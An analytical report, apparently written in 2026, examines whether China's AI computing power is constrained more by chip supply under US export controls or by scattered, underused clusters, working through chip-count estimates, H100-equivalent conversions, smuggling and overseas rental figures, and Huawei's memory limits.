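# Is China's AI compute limited by chip supply or by scattered, underused clusters?

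## The claim, and what would make it true

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips (or "cards" in Chinese sources), working on one job for weeks or months. The best known are the American company Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and the main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend line. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. China kept buying and making weaker ones in large numbers, and in 2024 reports appeared that many of them were idle. So either Chinese developers have too few good chips, or they have enough chips in the wrong places. The difference matters for policy because export controls limit the number and quality of chips a country can get but have much less effect on how it arranges them.

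A cluster is a set of AI chips joined by a network fast enough for them to work on one job. Clusters are mainly used for training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. In training, every chip works on part of the same calculation and has to swap results with the others at each step, so a slow link or a broken chip holds up the rest. An inference request needs a few chips for a few seconds, and many small sites can share that work. Scattering chips therefore harms training far more than inference. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from the state research institute CAICT, divides the work in roughly the same way. It assigns the pre-training of large foundation models to high-end clusters of ten thousand cards. It leaves inference, and the training of models with around ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer, to small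 and medium-sized centres.

### The puzzle of early 2025

Nicholas Welch, Lily Ottinger and Jordan Schneider set out the puzzle on 4 February 2025 in *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Reports of idle computing centres had been coming out of China since early 2024, and by that September, renting an Nvidia chip in the cloud cost less in China than in the United States. One would expect a country cut off from the best chips to have high rents and every chip in use. In October 2024, The Star's *Tech war* had already reported experts' warnings of a coming glut.

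ChinaTalk drew on two long Chinese articles from November 2024, Wu Junyu's "China's Computing Power — Is There Overcapacity?" in the business magazine Caijing and Zhang Shuai's "Too Many AI Computing Centers, Yet Not Enough Large Models" in the technology outlet TMTPost. The claim became famous through Caijing's report that China had added at least a million AI chips in 2024, enough "in theory" for several clusters of 100,000 GPUs.

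ChinaTalk took two explanations from these articles. One is that the chips were badly deployed. In the boom of 2023, companies and local governments rushed to buy GPUs, assuming that owning them would be profitable. Many had neither the engineers to run a cluster nor customers nearby, and the chips ended up in small, poor-quality data centres far from demand. On this account, China has a shortage of "high-quality compute" and a surplus of "low-quality compute", and a national total doesn't show either.

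An Lin, who directs a technology research centre at Alibaba Cloud, sorted China's "10,000-GPU clusters" into categories that provide the most useful terms for this explanation.

An calls a cluster "fake" when one company's 10,000 chips are spread across several data centres, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each. A "pseudo" cluster has all 10,000 in one building, but the owner splits them between separate jobs. Only a "true" cluster can use all 10,000 for a single model, though a chip count is the same for all three.

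ChinaTalk's other explanation is a gap in demand. By 2024, many of the companies that had rushed into foundation models had stopped training new ones. Of the 188 models that regulators had approved by October 2024, only about a tenth were still being trained, according to TMTPost. ChinaTalk's editors flagged those figures as unsourced, but TMTPost's English version, *Shifting Dynamics in AI Computing Power* (Sun, 2024), credits them to the newspaper Economic Observer. Caijing reported that training had slowed because the big companies had nearly matched GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and had no successor to chase yet. Inference was growing fast (Baidu's daily volume quadrupled between May and August 2024) but did not yet use all the capacity that training had freed. Some technical experts at the companies expected the gap to last until mid-2025.

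Bad deployment and a lull in demand can happen together, but bad deployment remains a problem after customers come back. A few hundred chips in a remote data centre with a slow network would still be no use for a large training run.

The claim lost some of this detail as others repeated it. By 12 March 2025, TrendForce's *China's AI Compute Dilemma* (2025) had repeated it from TechNews, which took it from Forbes. This version described the idle data centres as full of "advanced GPUs", whereas Caijing's million chips were Huawei chips and Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia had deliberately weakened for the Chinese market. It also omitted the expected end in mid-2025.

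### Why 100,000 chips

The 100,000-GPU benchmark came from what American companies were building in 2024. In July of that year Elon Musk announced that a cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, had begun training with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and two months later he said it would grow by another 100,000. Wang Yanpeng, who heads AI computing at the Chinese search company Baidu, called 100,000 GPUs the threshold for competing in large models. According to Sun, Wang reasoned that the computation a model needs is roughly its size multiplied by the amount of training data. He estimated that GPT-4's cluster had 20,000 to 30,000 GPUs and expected GPT-5, then unreleased, to need 50,000 to 100,000. These were an outsider's estimates of a competitor's plans, so the 100,000 figure deserves only moderate trust.

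Cluster size gets so much attention because it affects how long training takes. In principle, 25,000 chips can do in a year what 100,000 do in three months, but a developer who takes a year releases a model that rivals have already passed.

A count of chips also doesn't measure how good they are. The usual correction is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of an H100. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing for AI, rates Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, at roughly half an H100, so 100,000 H100e would take about 200,000 of them. The measure ignores memory, networking and software, so Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100e even though it has more and faster memory than the H100. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Sugon exhibited the first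 domestically produced 100,000-card cluster in July 2026. That cluster meets the 2024 yardstick in number of cards, but whether it does in H100e depends on which card it uses.

### What the export rules allowed

The chips in China's data centres are largely a record of what the rules permitted in the year of purchase.

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, brought in controls on advanced AI chips for China, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. Nvidia could still sell slowed-down versions of its best products, the A800 and H800.
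- October 2023: the bureau kept the licence requirement and closed loopholes, in the summary of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023). The H800 now needed a licence. Nvidia designed the weaker H20 to fit under the new limits.
- April 2025: Washington required a licence for the H20 as well, which stopped sales, and reversed course that summer. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) counts two rounds of H20 controls going on and off within the year.
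- January 2026: after President Trump's approval in December, the bureau moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of its US sales and requires independent testing in the United States. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits.
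- November 2026: a new rule reached chips outside China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals about 750 H100s, by a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

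US approval to sell chips to China does not guarantee supply. Beijing, too, has restricted H200 imports, to push its companies towards domestic chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Three days later Trump told reporters that he wanted only "older chips" sold to China and could accept selling none at all, WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

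### Two thought experiments

"Constrained" needs a definition, because almost any developer anywhere would like more chips. A workable one starts from the largest feasible training run: the most computation that one developer could put into one model in a reasonable time. As a rough formula,

R = N × s × u × T

where N is the country's stock of AI chips in H100e, s is the share of that stock that the largest single cluster can put on one job, u is the fraction of peak arithmetic that the run turns into useful work, and T is the length of the run.

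Two thought experiments each change one variable. In the pooling experiment, China keeps the same chips, but they are all in one place, under one owner, on one fast network, which raises s. In the supply experiment, China gets more or better chips, scattered as they are today, which raises N. Whichever change increases R more addresses the tighter constraint.

To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose a country has 500,000 H100e, with 20,000 in its largest cluster. Another 180,000 are idle or doing work that could wait, and the rest are busy serving users. Pooling the spare chips with the largest cluster would give 200,000, a tenfold gain. If free trade had instead quadrupled the stock, with the chips just as scattered, the largest cluster would have 80,000. That is only a fourfold gain, so fragmentation is the tighter constraint in this example.

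If instead only 20,000 of the 180,000 spare H100e were in chips with the memory and networking that a large run needs, pooling would give 40,000, a twofold gain, and supply would be the tighter constraint. The share of idle chips is the same in both cases, so the idle rate alone cannot show which constraint is tighter. We also need to know which chips are idle.

The test's result depends on how many extra chips we assume, because a large enough number would always beat pooling. The fairest number is probably what Chinese buyers would have bought without export controls, but nobody can observe that. The result also depends on who gets the chips, even if they are "scattered as before". If they went to new county-level data centres, the largest cluster would not grow at all, but if they went to Alibaba or ByteDance, it might grow by a larger percentage than the total supply. No country pools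 its chips perfectly, and Google and xAI do not lend each other their clusters, so the pooling experiment gives an upper limit on what better organisation could achieve.

The word "feasible" also matters, because companies may choose to do smaller training runs than they could. Caijing argued that Chinese companies slowed their training in 2024 because they had caught up with GPT-4 and saw no reason to spend more. If so, chips would sit idle even though neither chip supply nor scattered clusters was limiting training. The gap in demand that ChinaTalk describes is therefore a third possibility, and it could be mistaken for either of the other two in data from a single point in time.

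A country can be short of good chips and also waste many of those it has, so supply and fragmentation can both limit its compute at the same time. The largest run is proportional to N times s, so doubling either one doubles the run, and doubling both quadruples it.

A chip shortage can itself cause compute to be scattered. A planner at a large Chinese technology company told Caijing that in 2023 the company had paid one and a half to two times Nvidia's official prices and had bought up odd lots from small distributors. Buyers who fear that the next rule will cut them off take whatever chips they can get. According to Sun, unstable supply makes a single large cluster hard to build and leaves companies with several generations or makes of chip side by side. Chinese policy adds to this mix of chips, since government planners have refused energy quotas to new data centres that buy foreign GPUs.

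Scatter also causes shortages. When local governments and speculators hold chips they cannot use, developers who could use them face a shortage that the national total does not show. "We didn't know there were so many GPUs in China," one industry insider told TMTPost, blaming the scarcity on misallocation. The two experiments measure which constraint binds at a given moment, not how it arose. If export controls produced much of the scatter, lifting them would in time raise s as well as N, and the supply experiment, which holds the scatter fixed, would understate the effect of the controls.

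## How many AI chips China added in 2024

Caijing's Wu Junyu estimated that China added one million AI chips in 2024, made up of 700,000 Nvidia H20s and 300,000 Huawei chips. Nobody publishes a count of the AI chips that reach Chinese data centres, so Wu added up what the builders of those data centres were spending and judged how many chips the money had bought. ChinaTalk calls the estimate cautious, and later evidence suggests that it was too low. However, most of these chips are far weaker than an H100, so the count makes the added computing power look larger than it was.

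### From budgets to chips

Caijing sorted the builders into three groups and found a spending figure for each.

- Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's largest internet companies, made 50.44 billion yuan of capital investments in the first half of 2024. That was 121.6% more than a year earlier and the fastest growth since 2018. If the trend held, they would spend over 130 billion yuan in the full year.
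- China Mobile planned to invest 47.5 billion yuan in computing in 2024, and China Telecom 37 billion. The total for these two state-owned telecom operators, 84.5 billion yuan, was 13% more than in 2023.
- Local governments and state-owned enterprises had put at least 30 AI computing centres out to tender by 16 October, for at least 27.5 billion yuan.

The three add up to about 242 billion yuan, or $34 billion. Caijing treated capital spending as a good guide because companies mostly use it to buy chips and lease land, but it's a rough guide, since the same budgets pay for ordinary servers, buildings and cables. The 130 billion was also an optimistic projection. In *国产算力B端篇*, the brokerage analyst 缪 (2024) expected about 109 billion yuan from the same three companies. In the second quarter, Tencent's spending more than doubled while Baidu's fell by 22%.

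Caijing also used Nvidia's accounts as a guide, which show $6.16 billion of revenue from China in the first half of 2024, up 42.3% from a year earlier. Chinese technology companies still relied largely on Nvidia, so this revenue gives a more direct idea of how many chips they bought.

ChinaTalk reports these inputs and the final numbers but not the conversion between them, so the simplest check is to work backwards from the number of chips to their cost. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to make $12 billion selling AI GPUs to China* puts the H20's price at $12,000 to $13,000. At the middle of that range, 700,000 H20s cost about $8.75 billion, or 62 billion yuan. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives a price of about 120,000 yuan for the Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI chip in 2024, so 300,000 of those cost another 36 billion yuan. The million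 chips together would have cost about 98 billion yuan, or about 40% of the budgets that Caijing added up. The builders could therefore afford a million chips, but the budgets are nearly as consistent with half a million or a million and a half.

Nvidia's revenue in China narrows the range. Doubling the first-half figure gives $12.3 billion for the year, and 700,000 H20s would account for about 70% of it. The rest would cover everything else Nvidia sells in China, including graphics cards for PC gamers. So Caijing's H20 figure was reasonable in November 2024, given the half-year of accounts then available.

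There is less evidence for the Huawei figure. China Mobile sought more than 9,200 Ascend servers in two public tenders. At four to eight chips per server, that is between 37,000 and 74,000 chips. If local governments had spent their entire 27.5 billion yuan on Ascend 910Bs and nothing on buildings, they would have got about 230,000 chips. These purchases could plausibly make up a large part of the 300,000, but they aren't enough to confirm it.

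### What Caijing left out

The spending figures leave out several large buyers. ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Huawei are not listed companies and don't disclose their capital spending. China Unicom, the third big telecom operator, gave no figure for computing spending.

ByteDance is the most notable omission. *中国AI*, a report by the investment research firm Bernstein, lists ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as the top buyers of H20s, together accounting for over 80% of demand in 2024. The omission is less of a problem for the H20 count, because Nvidia's revenue from China includes what ByteDance paid. No comparable figure covers the chips that Huawei installed in its own data centres, so the Huawei half of the estimate is more likely to be too low.

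Smaller Chinese chipmakers added few chips to the total. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, Cambricon, shipped about 25,000 units of its main AI chip in 2024, probably including about 20,000 to ByteDance.

Smuggled chips could add a great deal. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a later attempt at a full count by ChinaTalk, uses an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk assumes that most of these chips were H100s and H200s, because smugglers have a strong incentive to carry the best chips. Each of those can do nearly seven times as much arithmetic per second as an H20.

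### Why other counts are higher

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, had given a larger number before Caijing did. In July 2024 it expected Nvidia to ship over a million H20s to China that year, for more than $12 billion, as TechNode's *Nvidia may earn $12 billion from shipping one million H20 AI chips* (2024) reported. It also expected Huawei to sell 550,000 Ascend 910Bs. According to Caijing, most people in the Chinese industry didn't believe these numbers.

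The two sets of figures measure somewhat different things. SemiAnalysis forecast sales, while Caijing estimated how many chips its three groups of builders had put into operation. Qian (2024), in *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales in China to Reach About USD12 Billion*, says most of the million H20s had still to arrive "in the next few months". Caijing's figures leave out chips that were in warehouses in December or in Huawei data centres, which SemiAnalysis's figures include.

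Caijing's insiders were probably too sceptical, at least about the H20. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's worldwide revenue from AI computing at $102.3 billion for the financial year from February 2024 to January 2025, and attributes about 13% of that, or $13.3 billion, to the H20. At Epoch's central price of about $12,200 per chip, that is 1.09 million chips. Epoch's price range of $10,000 to $15,000 gives 890,000 to 1.33 million, and even the low figure is well above Caijing's 700,000.

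ChinaTalk's later count is consistent with this, at about 1.5 million H20s sold to Chinese buyers up to April 2025, when Washington stopped the sales. Epoch records $4.6 billion of H20 sales, or about 400,000 chips, in the last quarter before the stop, which leaves 1.1 million for the year before. But ChinaTalk took its H20 figures from Epoch, so its count isn't independent confirmation. Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts estimated sales of about a million H20s, worth over $12 billion, for 2024. That estimate may not be independent either, because SemiAnalysis had forecast the same two numbers in July 2024.

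Estimates for Huawei vary more widely. The Financial Times reported 200,000 Ascend 910Bs for 2024, a figure Blablová and Rahman used when writing for Epoch in July 2025. Epoch has since treated that figure as an outlier in its dataset, relying instead on estimates of roughly 400,000 from the Chinese technology outlet 36kr and 450,000 from both Bernstein and SemiAnalysis. Epoch estimates about 400,000 Ascend 910Bs and 50,000 of the newer 910Cs. SemiAnalysis has also revised its forecast slightly downwards. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, most of them 910Bs.

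The higher Huawei figures are believable given the company's supply of parts. Huawei had obtained 2.9 million processor dies, the silicon that does the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) estimates that this was enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs over 2024 and 2025. A Huawei representative told Caijing that the 910 series also relied on high-bandwidth memory from SK hynix in South Korea, and that there was no good Chinese substitute. The "domestic" part of the 2024 total therefore depended largely on stockpiled foreign parts, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese factories could make in a year.

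Market shares don't show which estimate of the total is right, because the sources give similar ones. In Caijing's numbers, Nvidia made up 70% of the chips added, compared with about 65% in SemiAnalysis's. TrendForce put foreign chips at 63% of China's AI server market in 2024, while Bernstein put Nvidia at 66% of the market for AI GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

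### What a million chips amount to

The H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion, so an H20 counts as 0.15 H100e. The Ascend 910B counts as about 0.34. For Caijing's million chips the conversion is:

700,000 × 0.15 + 300,000 × 0.34 ≈ 205,000 H100e

Nvidia's and Huawei's chips each supply about half of the total. There are enough chips to fill ten clusters of 100,000, but their combined computing power is enough for only two.

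The answer depends a good deal on the assumptions. The number of chips is higher under SemiAnalysis's forecast. The 910C, which packs two dies into one chip, has a much higher ratio of about 0.77, so the answer also depends on which Ascend chips Huawei was shipping.

| Estimate for 2024 | H20s | Huawei chips | H100e if all Huawei chips were 910Bs | H100e if all were 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caijing | 700,000 | 300,000 | 205,000 | 335,000 |
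| SemiAnalysis forecast | 1,000,000 | 550,000 | 335,000 | 570,000 |

The figures in the last column are upper bounds because Huawei had barely begun making the 910C in 2024. It shipped about 50,000 of them, roughly a tenth of its output.

Both Huawei ratios are also softer than they look. Published figures for the 910B's 16-bit speed run from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the version, and that alone moves Caijing's 300,000 chips between about 85,000 and 120,000 H100e. For the 910C there is no published 8-bit figure, so Epoch assumes twice the 16-bit one. The result puts the 910C above the newer Ascend 950, which Epoch rates at only about half an H100. In DeepSeek's tests, which Blablová and Rahman cite, the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, below the 77% on paper. (DeepSeek is the Chinese developer whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025.)

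The best single estimate is probably based on the later counts. Epoch estimates Huawei's 2024 output at 180,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 130,000 to 240,000. Adding 1.1 million H20s brings the total to about 345,000 H100e. If 140,000 chips were also smuggled in, the total would be about 485,000 H100e.

China's official and industry statistics measure computing capacity in EFLOPS, where one EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. The market research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur put the country's AI computing capacity at 725.3 EFLOPS in 2024, 74.1% more than the year before, according to the reporter 谷. The increase of about 309 EFLOPS equals about 310,000 H100s, close to the estimate above, but this comparison is valid only if the statistics count 16-bit operations.

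The claim of "several 100,000-GPU clusters" is about right even in H100e, but only because two errors cancel. Caijing probably counted too few chips, and equating each chip with an H100 overstated their performance.

### Why the H20 is better than its ratio

Chinese companies bought a million H20s at $12,000 each, even though the chip has only 0.15 times the H100's arithmetic speed. They bought it because of its memory, which Nvidia made larger and faster than the H100's. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, against the H100's standard 80, and can read 4.0 terabytes per second from it, against the H100's 3.3.

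Memory speed matters so much for inference because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. It does about two operations with each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. At 8-bit precision, a parameter takes up one byte. A chip that serves b requests at once can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, so it does about 2b operations for every byte it reads.

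An H20 can do 296 trillion operations and read 4 trillion bytes per second, or 74 operations per byte, so arithmetic limits its speed only above 37 requests at a time. An H100 can do about 600 operations per byte and reaches that limit at 300 requests. With few requests at a time, memory speed limits both chips, most of the H100's extra arithmetic capacity goes unused, and the H20 is about 21% faster. The H100 catches up at around 45 requests, and by 300 it is nearly seven times as fast, which is the full difference in arithmetic speed between the chips.

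This calculation is simplified. Reading a user's prompt favours the H100, because the chip processes many tokens at once and needs to do a lot of arithmetic. Long conversations favour the H20, because the chip has to read separate stored data for each one. But the 21% agrees well with an earlier figure. Before the H20 went on sale, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) put its lead in language-model inference at over 20%.

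At the other extreme, ordinary training processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, so arithmetic speed is the main limit and the 0.15 figure is roughly fair.

Measuring in H100e also puts the Ascend 910B above the H20, which is doubtful. On paper, the Ascend can do more than twice as much arithmetic per second as the H20, but it reads from memory at only 1.6 terabytes per second. According to Tom's Hardware, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times in 2024 that the H20 performed better in practice. Most Chinese developers had also written their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which the H20 supports and Huawei's chips do not. Caijing described domestic chips as "usable" but not yet "good to use".

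Demand for the H20 depended on demand for inference. Chinese technology companies at first neglected the chip, according to ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era*, a translated QbitAI report. After DeepSeek's models became popular, they rushed to buy it, and Tencent alone ordered 100,000 to 200,000. Chips that could look like surplus during the lull of 2024 were therefore in demand a few months later.

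Chips suited to inference have also become useful for training. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Most of the computation goes into writing the attempts, which is inference. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues therefore expected H20s to help companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba improve their models as well as serve them. They describe a plausible division of labour in which a company does the first, heaviest stage of training on H800s and the later stages on H20s, then serves users on H20s and Ascends.

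### How far "enough for several clusters" goes

With a million chips added in 2024, China was not short of AI chips as such. Under any of the estimates, it could have put 100,000 H20s in one building and had plenty left. But that cluster would have only about 15,000 H100e, and what it could train would also depend on its network and software. Matching the arithmetic of 100,000 H100s would take about 670,000 H20s, nearly all of those in Caijing's estimate, or about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, all of the Huawei chips. Each of the "two clusters" in the conversion would therefore have used about a year's national supply of one kind of chip.

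County governments did not hold most of the H20s. If four companies took 80% of them, each got an average of 140,000 by Caijing's count or 220,000 by Epoch's, equivalent to about 21,000 to 33,000 H100e. A company that bought the average amount in 2024 and put every chip into one perfectly organised cluster would have had at most a third of the 100,000 H100e benchmark. ByteDance or Tencent may well have bought more than the average.

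At Epoch's price, 700,000 H20s cost about $8.5 billion. The same money would have bought about 300,000 H100s at Epoch's central 2024 price of about $28,000 each, with nearly three times the arithmetic capacity. This rough comparison slightly overstates the effect of the export rules, since a rush of Chinese orders would have pushed up the price of H100s, but it also leaves out any extra money that companies would have spent on better chips. It suggests that Chinese buyers got about two-thirds less arithmetic capacity for training from their Nvidia budgets because of the rules, wherever they put the chips.

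The argument that fragmentation limits China's AI compute depends more on the Huawei chips. According to Caijing, idleness was worst in the data centres of telecom operators and local governments, partly because these used domestic chips. If all 300,000 Huawei chips in Caijing's figures had been idle, which is certainly too many, pooling them in one place would have created a cluster of about 100,000 H100e. On paper, that would match the Memphis cluster at its launch and be several times what an average large buyer got from a year of H20s. The potential gain from pooling was large, provided that a developer could make all 300,000 chips work on one job.

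## How many AI chips China has and can obtain in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Chinese companies could use computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips (H100e), but more than a third of it was in rented data centres abroad. Of the roughly 1.8 million H100e in China, less than a third came from Nvidia chips at least as fast at arithmetic as the H100. New chips are arriving much faster than in 2024, but demand still exceeds supply.

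### The stock, source by source

ChinaTalk published the most complete public count in April 2026. Its analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated the computing power from each of four sources, with a 90% range for each.

| Source of the chips | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
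| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total is probably too wide. Its low and high ends match the sums of the four estimates' low and high ends, and the true total would be near either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, worked back from what Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million.

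Legal imports are the best documented part of China's chip stock because the sellers are listed companies that report their revenue. H20s account for 1.5 million of the roughly 2 million legally imported chips, but only 224,000 of their combined 460,000 H100e. Chinese buyers also got about 116,000 H800s, which match the H100's computing speed but have slower connections to other chips. About 320,000 more are older A100s and A800s, each with about a third of an H100's computing power. China has legally imported very few chips since the US stopped H20 sales in April 2025.

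The smuggling estimate is much less certain. Zakaria adds a median of 312,000 H100e for 2025 to the Center for a New American Security's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024. He raised the 2025 median from 240,000 because of a single case, in which US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000 H100e smuggled up to the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of the difference comes from Epoch's assumption that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each worth about two and a half H100s. Using Epoch's median instead of Zakaria's raises the estimated stock in China to about 2 million H100e, a third of it smuggled. At the top of Epoch's range, smuggled chips would make up most of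 the stock.

It's also unclear how many of the smuggled chips a developer can use in a large cluster, since Nvidia would not service them when they fail. Still, Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that China has built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, but that industry insiders consider these clusters far too few for the country's training needs.

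Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes next with 470,000 chips, but they are weak and add only 70,500 H100e. The total for Chinese chips depends heavily on the 910C, which is rated on paper at 0.77 of an H100. If it performs at 60% of an H100, as it did in DeepSeek's tests, the total falls by about 110,000 H100e.

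Zakaria calls the rented capacity the greatest uncertainty, although his range for smuggling is proportionally wider. Most of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, in data centres full of recent Nvidia chips. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* that overseas capacity makes up roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, slightly less than the 36% that Zakaria's medians imply.

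The delay in signals between China and the data centres is almost certainly no obstacle to using these chips for large-scale training, as one reader argued in response to ChinaTalk's doubts. Only the links inside the cluster have to be fast, and a developer in Beijing can start and monitor a job in Malaysia over an ordinary connection. Many Chinese labs have trained models in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Hindustan Times. Rules on sending Chinese user data abroad probably matter more than the delay, as the same reader pointed out.

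The pooling experiment can't include the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because a tenant can't move them into a data centre in China. That leaves about 1.8 million H100e that better organisation within China could pool. Chinese companies may also lose much of the rented capacity. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the American rule of November 2026 to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access".

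### Checking the count against official capacity

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to Ministry of Industry and Information Technology figures reported in TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). A month later, capacity was over 2,450 EFLOPS, according to figures from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, reported in ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026).

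Neither report states the numerical precision. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and twice as many 8-bit ones, so 2,185 EFLOPS equals about 2.2 million H100s if the ministry counts 16-bit operations and 1.1 million if it counts 8-bit ones.

The 16-bit reading fits the chip counts better. A government speech, cited in a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article, gives 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. That would be 1.6 million H100e at 16-bit precision or 800,000 at 8-bit. Zakaria counts 1.36 million H100e in legal imports and Chinese-made chips alone, so the 8-bit reading would mean that the government had missed more than half a million H100e that nobody had a reason to hide. At 16-bit precision, the official figure falls between Zakaria's 1.36 million and the 1.8 million that includes smuggled chips. Some of this agreement may be coincidence, because the government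 may count chips older than the A100, which Zakaria leaves out, and may miss some of the smuggled ones.

The official growth rate is harder to believe. A rise of 177% to 2,185 EFLOPS implies about 790 EFLOPS in mid-2025. Capacity would then have doubled in the second half of 2025, which would have required adding about 810,000 H100e in six months. Huawei's output for all of 2025 was about 800,000 chips, or roughly 550,000 H100e. Either a very large number of other chips arrived, or the ministry's figure and the one in the speech measure different things. The levels are useful as a rough check, but the change between dates is a poor measure of how many chips China added.

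### China's share of the world's AI chips

The AI chips in China make up 8% or 9% of the world's total, and rented capacity brings the share that Chinese companies can use to 13% or 14%. These shares are based on two estimates of the world total. ChinaTalk uses an Epoch figure of 20 million H100e for all the AI chips that the leading designers have sold. Epoch AI also equates 660,000 H100e with roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies about 22 million at the end of 2025.

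Patel and colleagues put the US share of the world's working capacity at more than 70% in September 2025. If that share was the same at the end of the year, the United States controlled over 15 million H100e, more than eight times what was in China. The US figure probably includes chips that American companies run abroad, so the ratio for chips on American soil would be lower.

The gap is growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, more than the world had at the start of the year. China's official target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, which at 16-bit precision equals about 9.9 million H100s, less than half of Nvidia's expected shipments for 2026.

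### Why memory limits Huawei

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Together they would have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. The share reaches 6% only at the ends of Epoch's ranges most favourable to Huawei. It is this small because Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the computing power.

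The number of chips depends mainly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. An Ascend 910C carries 128 gigabytes of HBM in eight 16-gigabyte stacks.

Chinese companies bought most of their HBM abroad just before the United States cut it off. Washington announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month, and in that gap Samsung sent China 7 million stacks. Patel and colleagues put the full stockpile at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. Its breakdown of Huawei's output for the year shows how much still depends on foreign memory:

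| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, no HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Half of the 1.5 million are 950PRs, which read memory at half the speed of the 910C. Huawei designed the 950PR for one stage of inference, processing the user's prompt. Counting Huawei's chips, or even their H100e, therefore overstates how many general-purpose AI chips China is gaining.

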